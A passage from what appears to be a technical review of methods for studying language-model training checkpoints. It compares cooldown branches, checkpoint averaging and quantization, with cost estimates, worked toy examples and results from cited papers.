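The study left out everything after step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable there. Pythia's learning rate falls from 38% of its peak to 10% over those steps, so the comparison provides little evidence about well-annealed weights. The estimate for the 14M model was already extremely high at step 90,000. The sampler's steps may have been too large for a more sharply curved loss surface. However, the rounding procedure, which involves no sampling, also failed at that checkpoint, so the weights themselves may have been the problem.

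In a WSD run such as SmolLM3, the learning rate is constant for most of training. If the comparison were repeated there and the LLC and the critical number still rose together during the constant phase, the schedule could not explain the link between them.

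## What a cooldown branch costs and what it changes

A cooldown branch removes most of the noise in a trunk checkpoint, but it takes a lot of compute and rarely changes only the learning rate.

To make a branch, a researcher copies the weights and optimizer state from a trunk checkpoint, then trains the copy while lowering the learning rate over a set number of tokens. The cooled weights are the ones to analyse. The trunk continues from the original checkpoint at the full rate, so the cooldown doesn't affect later trunk checkpoints. As *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* points out, the cooldown can also start long after the trunk has trained past that checkpoint, so published checkpoints are enough to make a branch.

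Changing only the learning rate is simplest. Dremov and colleagues found that switching off weight decay made a square-root cooldown slightly worse but could improve cooldowns that keep the rate high for longer, probably because switching it off acts like a further cut in the rate.

The starting point of a cooldown also matters, because the loss sometimes spikes at a high learning rate. In a 0.1B model, Wen and colleagues started one cooldown immediately after a spike, and it ended with a loss 0.02 nats higher than a cooldown that avoided the spike. That difference is about a third of the loss reduction from a whole cooldown in small models. They advise waiting until the loss recovers or starting from a checkpoint before the spike.

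The best length for a cooldown varies. In a 124M model, the benefit of a longer cooldown levelled off at about 20% of all steps. In a 210M model trained for 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps (5%) nearly matched a cosine run. Wen and colleagues saw little difference between 8% and 12%. The convex bound that Schaipp and colleagues studied suggests that longer cooldowns keep helping if the trunk's learning rate is high, but that a cooldown can be too long if the rate is low.

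### The cost of ten snapshots

Suppose a trunk runs for T tokens, and a researcher wants cooled versions of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, at 0.1T, 0.2T and so on up to T. If the cooldown makes up a share c of its branch's total length, a branch from a checkpoint at D tokens needs

cooldown tokens = D × c/(1 − c)

At 20%, each cooldown is D/4. The ten starting points add up to 5.5T, so the ten cooldowns take about 1.4T, more than the trunk. At 10%, each cooldown is D/9 and the total is about 0.6T.

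| Cooldown as a share of its branch | Ten evenly spaced checkpoints | Ten checkpoints, each at twice the tokens of the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.38T | 0.50T |
| 10% | 0.61T | 0.22T |
| 5% | 0.29T | 0.11T |

Branches from later checkpoints take more tokens, and with even spacing the last three take almost half of the branch total. Doubling the distance each time takes far fewer tokens and gives more detail early in training, when models change fastest. Even the option in the table that uses the most tokens needs about 2.4T for the trunk and its branches, while training ten separate models to the same final lengths would take about 6.9T.

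Giving each of SmolLM3's 105 trunk checkpoints a 10% cooldown would take about 58 trillion tokens, almost six times the length of the trunk. If each cooldown were instead fixed at 5 billion tokens, the length *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used for a 1B model, the total would be about 0.5 trillion. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* continued SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, which took more than 50 hours on four GPUs. At that speed, a 5-billion-token branch would take about 250 GPU-hours, and a 10% cooldown from the end of the trunk would take more than 55,000.

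### Continuing from the cooled weights

WSD-S raises the learning rate again after each cooldown and continues from the cooled weights, so the tokens used in one cooldown also count towards the next snapshot. For snapshots at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps with 10% cooldowns, ordinary WSD takes 53,750 steps in total and WSD-S takes 50,000.

Only someone training a new model can make this saving, because the cooldowns have to be part of the run. Wen and colleagues also lowered the learning rate only to a tenth of its peak. If the excess loss is proportional to the learning rate, about a tenth of that loss would remain in each snapshot.

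Checkpoints saved between cooldowns also vary more than those from an ordinary trunk. After the learning rate goes back up, noise returns quickly in steep directions but slowly in flat ones, so a checkpoint saved soon after a restart may be less noisy than one saved just before the next cooldown, even though both were saved at the same learning rate.

### Whether a constant correction can replace the branch

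If a cooldown always improved the loss by the same percentage, a researcher could measure the loss on the trunk and adjust it by that percentage. Von Rütte and colleagues concluded that this adjustment works. In their diffusion language models, cooldown improved the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.138 percentage points, and left the best learning rate and batch size largely unchanged.

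Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, tested the same claim on ordinary language models and disagreed with it. They found that the gain from the cooldown was larger at higher learning rates, with smaller batches, in longer runs and in larger models. The best learning rate after the cooldown was up to about four times the best rate before it, and the best batch size was often smaller.

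| | Von Rütte and colleagues | Ajroldi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model type | Diffusion | Next-token prediction |
| Model sizes | 25M and 85M, with a check at 3B and 10B | 47M to 1.7B |
| Training text | 1.6B to 52B tokens in the main experiments | 6B to 300B tokens |
| Learning rates | Two or three per batch size in the main experiments | Five, over a 16-fold range |
| Optimizer | LaProp (a variant of Adam), no weight decay | AdamW |
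| Cooldown | Last 20%, to zero | Last 20%, to 10⁻⁵ |

The two results differ even on whether the gain in nats grows or shrinks as the loss falls. If the gain were a constant 2.45% of the loss, it would fall from 0.078 nats at a loss of 3.2 to 0.064 nats at a loss of 2.6. Ajroldi and colleagues saw the gain in nats grow with longer training and larger models, both of which lower the loss.

The cooldowns can't explain much of this. Both teams lowered the learning rate over the last 20% of training, and a final rate of 10⁻⁵ is at most 4% of the peak rates that Ajroldi and colleagues tried, so little noise should remain in either case.

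The range of settings probably explains more. A 16-fold range of learning rates includes runs with very different amounts of noise, while von Rütte and colleagues mostly stayed close to the best settings. In their fits, when the amount of text grows tenfold, the best batch size grows about 6.6 times but the best learning rate only 1.9 times. Longer runs at the best settings therefore have less noise per step, which could offset the growth in the gain. But von Rütte and colleagues also followed a single run with fixed settings, and the gain stayed steady there too.

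Weight decay could account for that. Without it, the weights grow and each step becomes smaller relative to them, much as if the learning rate were falling. The trunk would then have less noise for a late cooldown to remove. This is a guess, and training the same model with and without weight decay would test it.

The evidence for a constant gain in large models is also indirect. For their 3B and 10B models, von Rütte and colleagues extended the loss trend from just before the cooldown to estimate the final loss without one. They didn't train either model at the high learning rate to the end. An error of 0.5% in that estimate would equal a fifth of the gain they were trying to measure.

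Theory supports the shift in the best learning rate that Ajroldi and colleagues report. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) finds that changing the share of the run spent cooling down changes the best learning rate by a factor that doesn't depend on the run's length. It cites tuned Llama-style models in which the best rate for a linear decay over the whole run was about twice the best rate for a 20% cooldown. Von Rütte and colleagues could have missed a small shift if their test used learning rates as widely spaced as those in their main experiments, where neighbouring values differ by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Ajroldi and colleagues may have underestimated the shift, because the best trunk rate was always the lowest one they tried.

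A formula may be able to replace the constant. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) adds a cooldown term to its prediction of the loss of models trained on text and images. In that fit, the gain from the cooldown on text grows with model size and is larger when text is scarce in the training mix, while the gain on image captions hardly depends on model size. So a correction fitted to one kind of data may be wrong for another.

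Ajroldi and colleagues have released all their checkpoints and losses, so anyone could calculate the percentage gain along the path of best settings without training a model. (They also report that cooldowns took 78.6% of their compute. The lengths they list imply about 40% for a full run with all nine cooldowns.)

Even a perfect correction would be of limited use for interpretability, because it predicts the loss of a cooled model but provides no weights to probe. The shift in the best learning rate does matter, because someone who picks the trunk with the lowest loss for analysis will tend to choose one with a low learning rate, which may be the worse model after a cooldown. Guide Labs' estimate of the best model size also appeared to shift after cooling.

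### Separating the lower rate from the extra text

A cooled branch also trains on extra text, which developers often take from a better data mix. Li and Subramani saw OLMo-2-1B's accuracy on addition problems rise from 2% to 37% across its cooldowns on curated data, and they think the data is probably the reason.

The control is a second branch from the same checkpoint, trained on the same tokens in the same order at the unchanged learning rate. If the cooled branch trains on the data the trunk would see next, the trunk can serve as the control and no extra training is needed. The researcher only needs a trunk checkpoint saved after the same number of tokens as the cooled branch.

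| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint and constant-rate branch | The extra text |
| Constant-rate branch and cooled branch, same text | The lower learning rate |
| Cooled branch on the trunk's data and cooled branch on the special mix | The change of data during a cooldown |
| Starting checkpoint and cooled branch on the special mix | Nothing on its own, since all three effects are combined |

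The effect of changing the data can depend on the learning rate schedule. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without more curated data in the last 10% of training. WSD with more curated data gave the best benchmark score, but adding this data under the cosine schedule slightly lowered the score. The developers suspect that the model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine run is too low for this. The effect of a data mix measured at one learning rate therefore may not hold at another.

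Even with identical text, the two branches differ in more than noise. A linear cooldown to zero has half the summed learning rate of a constant-rate branch of the same length, so its weights have probably made less progress along the valley. A checkpoint saved halfway through the constant-rate branch has the same summed rate as the finished cooldown, but half the extra text. If a feature is stronger in the cooled branch than at both the middle and the end of the constant-rate branch, neither the extra text nor the difference in progress is likely to be the reason. Branches also vary with the order of their data, so repeating the pair with another order would show whether the difference is larger than chance.

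*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* includes a small experiment of this kind. The experiment continued a SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half, and tracked how sensitive the model was to random changes in its weights. It had to use a different data mix from SmolLM3's, and according to the paper, 2,000 steps is probably too few for a reliable result. A smaller model would make it practical to run the same test for long enough to be useful.

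### How far to lower the rate

Most of these branches lower the learning rate to zero or close to it, but the last part of the decay may have little effect. The developers of K2-V2, an open 70B model, planned a cosine decay from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to zero. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the norm of the weights (their overall length as a vector) stopped changing once the rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1% of the peak. In a version held at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, the norm kept falling. The developers chose that version and suggested that the lower rates may have reached the limits of numerical precision.

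Rounding is a concern with bfloat16, the 16-bit number format used in this run. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, 40 times the size of a typical step at this learning rate. A program that stores weights only in this format rounds such steps away. But for weights of that size, the problem would begin when the learning rate fell to about a fifth of K2-V2's peak, long before it reached 1%. Many training programs also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up.

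The schedule alone could explain the flat norm. The comparison covers the last 20,000 of 1.25 million steps. By then, a cosine schedule that decays to zero has lowered the learning rate to below 0.1% of its peak, and the average rate over those steps is about a fiftieth of the rate in the other version. If the norm drifts at a speed proportional to the learning rate, it would look almost flat at any precision. Individual weights can also change while the norm stays the same.

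None of this is a strong reason to avoid decaying to zero in a branch. A linear cooldown from SmolLM3's rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ spends less than 1% of its steps below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so those steps use little compute. In a 257M test model, K2-V2's developers reached a loss of 2.815 with a cosine decay to zero and 2.845 with a decay to 10% of the peak. However, *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports a slightly lower average benchmark score for a 1B model with a cosine decay to zero (45.88) than with one to 10% (46.26). The final rate can therefore affect results a little, so all the branches in a series should use the same one.

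### The case against branches in developmental studies

A cooldown branch shows what the run could have become if the learning rate had been lowered at that checkpoint. The main run never passes through the cooled weights, so a feature that exists only in a branch can't have influenced anything the main run learned later. This is a serious drawback when studying how one ability builds on another.

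The cooldown may also create such features. If a structure is stable only in the sharply curved regions that Belloni and colleagues found the trunk can't reach, it could appear in every branch but never in the trunk. A series of branches would then show a steady, convincing development that never happened in the trunk.

Branches also make it ambiguous when a feature appeared. With a 20% cooldown, a branch that leaves the trunk at 0.8T tokens ends at T, so a feature that first appears in that branch could be dated to either point. The gap between the two points widens during training, because cooldowns that take a fixed share of total tokens get longer. Fixed-length cooldowns keep the gap constant, but they may leave more noise in late checkpoints than in early ones if noise builds up in flat directions as the trunk continues.

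Applying a cooled branch's linear probe to the trunk can help resolve these doubts. If the probe fails on the starting checkpoint but works on later trunk checkpoints, the feature probably appeared in the branch before it appeared in the trunk. If neither that probe nor a newly trained one detects the feature at any trunk checkpoint, the lower learning rate or the branch's data probably created it, and the constant-rate control can help show which.

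The objection applies less to WSD-S, because its run passes through the cooled weights and continues training from them. But the repeated cooldowns then become part of the development being studied. Wen and colleagues compared only the losses of WSD-S and ordinary WSD, so features could form in a different order in the two kinds of run even if their losses are similar.

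## Weight averages as a substitute for cooldown

Averaging the weights of existing checkpoints, also called merging, requires no training, only a series of checkpoints and enough memory to hold the weights. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) relates the idea to methods from around 1990 for averaging the steps of a noisy optimizer. Sanyal and colleagues applied it to language-model pretraining in 2023. According to *Trajectory Soup* (2026), they saw larger gains at high learning rates and with well-spaced checkpoints, as the valley picture would predict.

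### Two averages and their ages

Latest weight averaging (LAWA) takes the plain mean of the last K checkpoints, saved s steps apart:

average at step T = (1/K) × [weights at T + weights at (T − s) + … + weights at (T − (K − 1)s)]

LAWA averages the latest K checkpoints, saved s steps apart, so their mean age is (K − 1)s/2 steps. An exponential moving average (EMA) updated every s steps keeps a share β of the old average and takes the rest from the current weights, so its mean age is sβ/(1 − β) steps. In a quadratic valley where each checkpoint has an independent displacement, LAWA leaves 1/K of the excess loss and the EMA leaves (1 − β)/(1 + β).

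Setting β = (K − 1)/(K + 1) gives LAWA and the EMA the same mean age and the same remaining noise. With K = 8 and β = 0.78, each leaves an eighth of the excess loss and has a mean age of 3.5 checkpoint intervals. LAWA's oldest checkpoint is 7 intervals old, but the EMA has 13% of its weight on checkpoints older than that.

In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a plain mean of checkpoints with exponential moving averages (EMAs) on a 124M GPT-2, using checkpoints saved 500 steps apart. The plain mean of eight checkpoints had a lower and steadier loss than EMAs with β = 0.8 and β = 0.9. The mean age of the checkpoints is 4,500 steps in the EMA with β = 0.9 and 1,750 in the plain mean, so lag may explain that EMA's higher loss. The EMA with β = 0.8 nearly matches the plain mean in age and noise, so its higher loss may come from the older checkpoints in its tail.

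### How averaging imitates a decay

Let A, B, C and D be four successive checkpoints, and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the total updates between them. Then B = A + u₁, C = A + u₁ + u₂ and D = A + u₁ + u₂ + u₃, so

(A + B + C + D)/4 = A + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

An equal average of four successive checkpoints keeps three quarters of the first update between them, half of the second and a quarter of the third, much like a linear cooldown of the learning rate. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *WSM* to other checkpoint weights, where the share of an update that survives is the total weight on all the checkpoints saved after it. We can also work backwards from a cooldown shape to the checkpoint weights that imitate it.

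| Weights on A, B, C and D | Shares kept of u₁, u₂ and u₃ | Similar cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 75%, 50%, 25% | Linear |
| 50%, 21%, 16%, 13% | 50%, 29%, 13% | 1 − √x |
| 7%, 13%, 27%, 53% (an EMA with β = 0.5, cut to four checkpoints) | 93%, 80%, 53% | Square, 1 − x² |

In Tian and colleagues' tests, averaging checkpoints with weights that imitate a 1 − √x cooldown gave an average benchmark score of 64.06, compared with 63.95 for the plain mean and 63.01 for an EMA. They take this ranking as support for the analogy with cooldown, because square-root cooldowns also tend to work well. But if the checkpoints' displacements are independent, equal weights always leave the least noise. With four checkpoints, the square-root weights leave 34% of the excess loss, compared with 25% for equal weights, and they also produce an older model because they favor earlier checkpoints.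 The 0.11-point gap between the square-root weights and the plain mean is too small to show which reasoning is right.

### Why an average is not a cooled model

In a real cooldown, each smaller step changes the weights at which the next gradient is computed. Merging only rescales updates already computed at the noisy weights produced by a high learning rate. Tian and colleagues' derivation also leaves out the optimizer's state, which in AdamW carries information from one step to the next.

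Averaging and cooldown can give different results even without noise, as in the case of a single weight x with loss ½x². Starting from x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.5, the trunk visits 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which average 0.47. A cooldown from the same start, with the learning rate multiplied by ¾, ½ and ¼ in turn, visits 1, 0.63, 0.47 and 0.41. Averaging applies the same three multipliers to the trunk's updates, but it gives 0.47 where the cooldown ends at 0.41.

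With noise, the comparison depends on how many checkpoints are available. The next table covers 10,000 steps of the earlier one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Object | Excess loss, curvature 1 | Excess loss, curvature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk checkpoint | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| End of a linear cooldown | 0.0007 | 0.019 |
| Mean of 10 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
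| Mean of the weights at every step | 0.00005 | 0.018 |

In the steep direction, the cooldown removes more noise than averaging the ten checkpoints does, but averaging every step would remove even more. In the flat direction, all three methods leave most of the noise, because the weight's position stays correlated with its earlier position for about 10,000 steps.

Noise can also change the path of training, and averaging does not undo that. In the loss ½yx², for example, y is a positive weight that sets the curvature in the x direction. If x stays at zero, the loss is zero for every y, so y does not change. If x fluctuates around zero with variance V, the average gradient for y is V/2, so training steadily lowers y and moves the weights towards a flatter region of the loss. Averaging checkpoints brings x close to zero but does not reverse the fall in y.

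*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory around this effect. It derives a differential equation, the central flow, for the time-averaged path of an oscillating optimizer. This path differs from gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would follow. For gradient descent, the measured loss is the loss along the central flow plus a contribution from the oscillations. These two parts are much like the river and hill components. The loss along the central flow falls steadily even when the measured loss does not.

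The theory covers training in which every step uses the whole dataset, so the oscillations come from large steps rather than random batches. Cohen and colleagues leave the random case open. If something similar holds there, averaging the weights approximates the smooth path of the high-rate run, including its push towards flatter regions of the loss. A cooldown gradually removes that push, which fits Belloni and colleagues' finding that cooling moves the weights into sharper regions. An averaged model should then be in a flatter region than a model cooled down from the same run.

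### Choosing a window

A short window leaves noise in the directions where the weights wander slowly. A long window mixes in checkpoints from a less trained model. In the river example from earlier, the noise adds 0.026 to the loss and the river component falls by 0.00001 per step. Averaging K checkpoints that are s steps apart gives a loss above the current valley floor of

0.026/K + 0.00001 × (K − 1)s/2

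With checkpoints 100 steps apart, averaging eight lowers this from 0.026 to 0.007. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, averaging eight raises it to 0.038, which is worse than no averaging, and the best choice is two. In general, the best number is about

K ≈ √(2 × excess loss / improvement in loss per interval)

The model improves more slowly late in training, so the best averaging window gets longer. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair et al., 2026) used an exponential moving average whose window grew in proportion to the length of the run so far.

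Published recommendations for the length of the averaging window vary. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, found that a window of about 1% of the run consistently worked well, but the learning rate was falling in most of their runs. Tian and colleagues averaged checkpoints saved before the learning rate was lowered and found that longer windows tended to help, with diminishing returns. The number of checkpoints averaged within a fixed window of 80 billion tokens mattered less. The benchmark average was 60.33 without averaging, 62.77 with two checkpoints, 63.36 with four, 63.78 with eight and 63.63 with sixteen.

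The wide spacing of SmolLM3's public trunk checkpoints limits how many are worth averaging. *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from merging them at about 8.1 trillion tokens. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 points with five checkpoints, 1.0 with ten and only 0.1 with fifteen. Even with five, the checkpoints are on average about 190 billion tokens behind the newest one.

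A window chosen for its loss may still be too long for dating a rapid change. Suppose developers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and an ability forms between steps 20,000 and 21,000. In the simplest case it depends on one weight that jumps from 0 to 1. It might instead depend on two such weights multiplied together, as when one layer writes information and a later layer reads it. In the mean of the last eight checkpoints, the ability has these strengths:

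| Step | Raw checkpoint | Average, one weight | Average, two weights multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21,000 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 24,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 26,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 28,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A change that took less than 1,000 steps now appears to take 8,000. If we date an ability by when it reaches half strength, the one-weight ability appears at step 24,000 and the two-weight ability at step 26,000.

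Averaging can reverse the apparent order of two developments. A one-weight ability that forms 1,000 steps after the two-weight ability would reach half strength at step 25,000, so it would appear to come first. Analysts with the whole series can centre the window on the step being studied, using checkpoints from both sides. This removes the lag, but averaging still blurs changes over time, so the order in this example would still be wrong. Averages are therefore safer for studying slow trends than for dating circuits, and any sudden change needs to be checked against the raw checkpoints.

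### Evidence on loss and benchmark scores

Ajroldi and colleagues tested LAWA and EMA on seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms. The tasks include translation, speech recognition and image classification, but not ordinary language-model pretraining. When averaging was added to a normal schedule, training needed only 78% of the usual steps to reach the target scores. Averages from the middle of a long run did about as well as separate runs with a faster decay. But when the learning rate never fell, averaging gave worse final results than a normal schedule on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied a lot between runs. The researchers conclude that averaging can stand in for a short decay but cannot fully replace a schedule.

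Tian and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a much larger language model, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion parameters. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks (the experts), so only 1.4 billion parameters are active for any one token. After training on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, the team trained two branches on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data. They lowered the learning rate in one branch, and kept it constant and merged checkpoints in the other.

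| Measure | Decayed | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | 62.67 | 63.95 |
| Average score after fine-tuning | 62.90 | 64.07 |
| Language-modelling loss | 0.675 | 0.697 |

The merged model scored higher on benchmarks than the decayed model, but its loss was about 3% higher. Tian and colleagues suggest that it generalises better. Alternatively, the constant-rate branch may have learned more from the new data because its updates stayed large. This would fit their finding that merging had a smaller advantage over decay when the data did not change. The team also tried several merging windows and reported the best-scoring checkpoint from each method, which gave the merged model more chances to score well.

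Their most relevant test for trunk checkpoints used ordinary pretraining data. At several points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, they merged four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens. The merged models scored close to models whose learning rate had been decayed over a full 100 billion tokens. Merging may therefore be a good way to predict a cooled model's benchmark scores, even if the two models differ internally.

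Curci and colleagues provide an independent comparison on a 2B model family, with 15 checkpoints about 4 billion tokens apart.

| Tokens | Raw trunk | Merged trunk | Cooled | Cooled and merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 629B | 52.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| 1,342B | 53.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| 2,306B | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Merging matched the whole gain from cooldown at the first point, about 90% of it at the second and 70% at the third. The share may have fallen because the later two cooldowns removed more noise, since they lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak while the first stopped at 10%. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that merging works less well late in training.

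The strongest evidence that averages can match a schedule on loss comes from Meterez and colleagues. They trained 150M-parameter models on up to 32 times the text that scaling laws recommend for that size, and 300M-parameter models on up to 16 times. They tuned a separate cosine run for each training length. A single constant-rate run with the growing EMA stayed close to the best cosine result at almost every length. They chose this run's settings for how closely it tracked the cosine results, but settings chosen at 4 times the recommended amount of text also kept tracking them on longer runs. Hägele and colleagues used a fixed-length window and found that averaging did not fully close the gap to a cooldown. The growing window may explain the difference in results.

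Weight averaging and cooldown remove much of the same noise, so doing both adds little. Tian and colleagues found no improvement from merging checkpoints saved during a cooldown, or from applying a cooldown to a merged model. Curci and colleagues also saw no consistent benefit from starting a cooldown with merged weights. Merging the cooldown checkpoints of SmolLM3 lowered accuracy by up to 1.4 points.

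Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, show why a cooled run can get worse. They mixed the last checkpoint with a LAWA average:

returned weights = (1 − α) × last checkpoint + α × average

Under a quadratic loss, the expected change from this mixing is

α × (cost of lag − benefit from less noise) + ½α² × (squared distance between the last checkpoint and the average)

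with the distance weighted by curvature. A little averaging helps if it removes more noise than it costs in lag. The squared term grows faster than the linear one, so full averaging can still be too much.

The test used a 286M model and averaged eight checkpoints from the last 7.5% of training. When the learning rate had fallen to 5% of its peak, the best α was 0.40 and a full average was worse than the last checkpoint. When it stopped falling at 15%, the best α rose to 0.70. The trend suggests that trunk checkpoints, at 100% of the peak, can benefit from nearly full averaging if they are close enough together. The differences were consistent across five data orders but tiny, at most about 0.006 bits per byte of text.

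The best amount of averaging also differed between parts of the network. Ousherovitch and Wang selected an α of 0 for the embeddings, 0.65 for the hidden matrices and 0.45 for the readout. Using separate values improved the loss only slightly over a single α. Still, the averaging window with the best overall loss may not be the best one for studying the embeddings or the readout.

Some released models are averages of several checkpoints. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model made by averaging six checkpoints saved over 469 steps (about 2.95 billion tokens), after the developers had partly lowered the learning rate and then held it constant. The difference between such a model and one of its earlier checkpoints also includes the effect of averaging.

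### Merging before measuring progress

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging recent checkpoints before every evaluation, while training continues from the unmerged weights. It treats each checkpoint as an ideal set of weights plus zero-mean random noise. If the noise in N checkpoints is independent, merging them divides its variance by N. For some tests, the researchers also generate several answers per question and check whether any is correct.

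They measured the smoothness of progress with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher and about 0 if scores rise and fall at random. Merging five checkpoints raised the average correlation on four maths and coding tests in all three of their models:

| Model | Raw checkpoints | Five merged | Five merged and 16 answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.635 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
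| 4B mixture of experts | 0.640 | 0.705 | 0.779 |
| 8B mixture of experts | 0.652 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

On a wider set of 14 benchmarks, merging four checkpoints raised the correlation on 13. The evidence for individual tests is weaker, since the 1B model's 95% confidence intervals with and without the full method overlap on all four tests. Merging twelve checkpoints instead of eight lowered the correlation on 10 of the 14 benchmarks, but it also left fewer points to correlate, because the first merged model needs twelve checkpoints.

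A smoother curve is not always more faithful. If a model really lost an ability briefly and then recovered it, merging would tend to hide the dip and raise the correlation. Merging does have one advantage over averaging the scores of several checkpoints. Wang and colleagues found that a merged model scores higher than the mean of the checkpoints it combines. Noise lowers each checkpoint's score, and averaging the scores keeps that penalty, while merging the weights cancels the part of the noise that differs between checkpoints.

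The assumption of independent noise probably fails for part of the network. When the noise terms have an average correlation r, the remaining variance is

(1/N) × [1 + (N − 1)r] of the original

Wang and colleagues argue that r is close to zero because their checkpoints are billions of tokens apart and correlations fade exponentially. With 12.5 billion tokens between checkpoints and about 16 million tokens per batch, the spacing is about 780 steps. Whether that is enough depends on the forgetting time:

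| Forgetting time | Correlation between neighbouring checkpoints | Noise variance left after merging four |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.00 | 25% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.46 | 49% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.92 | 91% |
| 27,000 steps | 0.97 | 96% |

The last row applies to a weight that hardly affects the loss. Only weight decay pulls such a weight back, which takes about 27,000 steps at the team's learning rate of 3.74 × 10⁻⁴ and decay strength of 0.1. Independence is therefore a reasonable assumption for steep directions but not for the flattest ones. Wang, Liu and Chen found that noise can fade as a power law across many directions, which is also evidence against a single short forgetting time.

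Researchers could test whether neighbouring checkpoints have correlated noise by comparing the loss at the midpoint of two neighbours with the loss at the midpoint of two distant checkpoints. If two checkpoints have the same excess loss and their noise has correlation r, their midpoint has (1 + r)/2 of that excess. So if the neighbours' midpoint improves less on its endpoints than the distant pair's does, after allowing for the model's progress, the neighbours' noise is correlated. This tests only the noise that affects the loss, so a researcher who studies neurons or probes would also need to compare distances between weights or hidden states at several spacings.

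### What is known about the internals of averaged models

An average is a set of weights that the run never visited, and its low loss does not prove that it contains the same circuits as the checkpoints that went into it. Suppose one layer writes a feature in a certain direction and a later layer reads from that direction. Over the window, both directions rotate together by 60°, so the circuit works equally well at each end. Averaging the two endpoints shortens each direction to 87% of its original length and reduces the signal between the layers to 75% of its original strength. Anyone who measures a feature's development by the length of its direction could mistake the rotation for weakening.

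This kind of rotation is plausible because Wilam found that the neurons that respond to Python grammar keep changing throughout OpenCoder's trunk. Its effect on an average depends on how far the directions turn within the window, which researchers could measure before merging.

Zhou and colleagues found that the loss of their GPT-2 dipped in the middle of a line between two neighbouring raw checkpoints, but fell steadily along a line between neighbouring merged ones. They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For five consecutive merged checkpoints, one direction, which they interpret as the river, accounted for over 94% of the variation. The variation among raw checkpoints was more spread out.

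But smoothing alone can produce a figure this high. Each merged model was the mean of eight checkpoints, so neighbouring merged models shared seven of the eight. If the raw weights took a purely random walk in a space with millions of dimensions, about 96% of the variation among five consecutive averages would lie along one direction. For sixteen averages the figure would be about 84%, and Zhou and colleagues report more than 80%. Over short stretches of a path, smoothing a random walk does create a single dominant direction, contrary to what they argue.

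The loss results are better evidence of real progress along a shared direction. The loss fell between merged checkpoints, and moving the weights further along the same line lowered it again without any training, which would not happen with a random walk. The results support a smooth path of improving models, but they don't show that the path is one-dimensional or that circuits survive averaging.

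Curci and colleagues compared hidden states, output scores and predicted probabilities between raw checkpoints about 8 billion tokens apart, using one batch from a common-sense test. The distances stayed broadly level on the trunk and shrank as the learning rate fell, so part of the movement in the trunk's weights changes the hidden states. They did not compare an averaged model with a cooled one in this way.

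Tian and colleagues did find an internal difference, with the merged model spreading work more evenly across its experts than the decayed one. In their mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token in most layers. The busiest expert in a layer handled about 55% more than the average load in the merged model and 60% more in the decayed one. The least used expert handled about 20% less than average in the merged model and 32% less in the decayed one. The merged model's higher learning rate during the last 400 billion tokens could have caused this difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

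A more direct test would train two branches from one trunk checkpoint on the same text, one with a cooldown and one at a constant learning rate. Researchers would average checkpoints from the constant-rate branch, then apply the cooled model's linear probes and feature directions to that average without retraining them. They would also measure the loss along the line between the averaged weights and the cooled model's weights. If the loss stayed steady and the probes and directions transferred, that would be good evidence that the average can replace the cooled branch for those measurements. If the loss stayed low but the probes failed, the two models would perform equally well but represent information differently.

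## Quantization as a test of whether cooled and averaged weights are alike

Quantization rounds a model's weights so that they can be stored with fewer bits. This shifts every weight slightly, and the resulting increase in loss depends on how steeply the loss rises around the original weights. Two models with the same loss before quantization can therefore have very different losses afterward. In the published comparisons, coarse rounding usually raises the loss less for averaged trunk checkpoints than for cooled models, even though cooled models have the lower loss before rounding.

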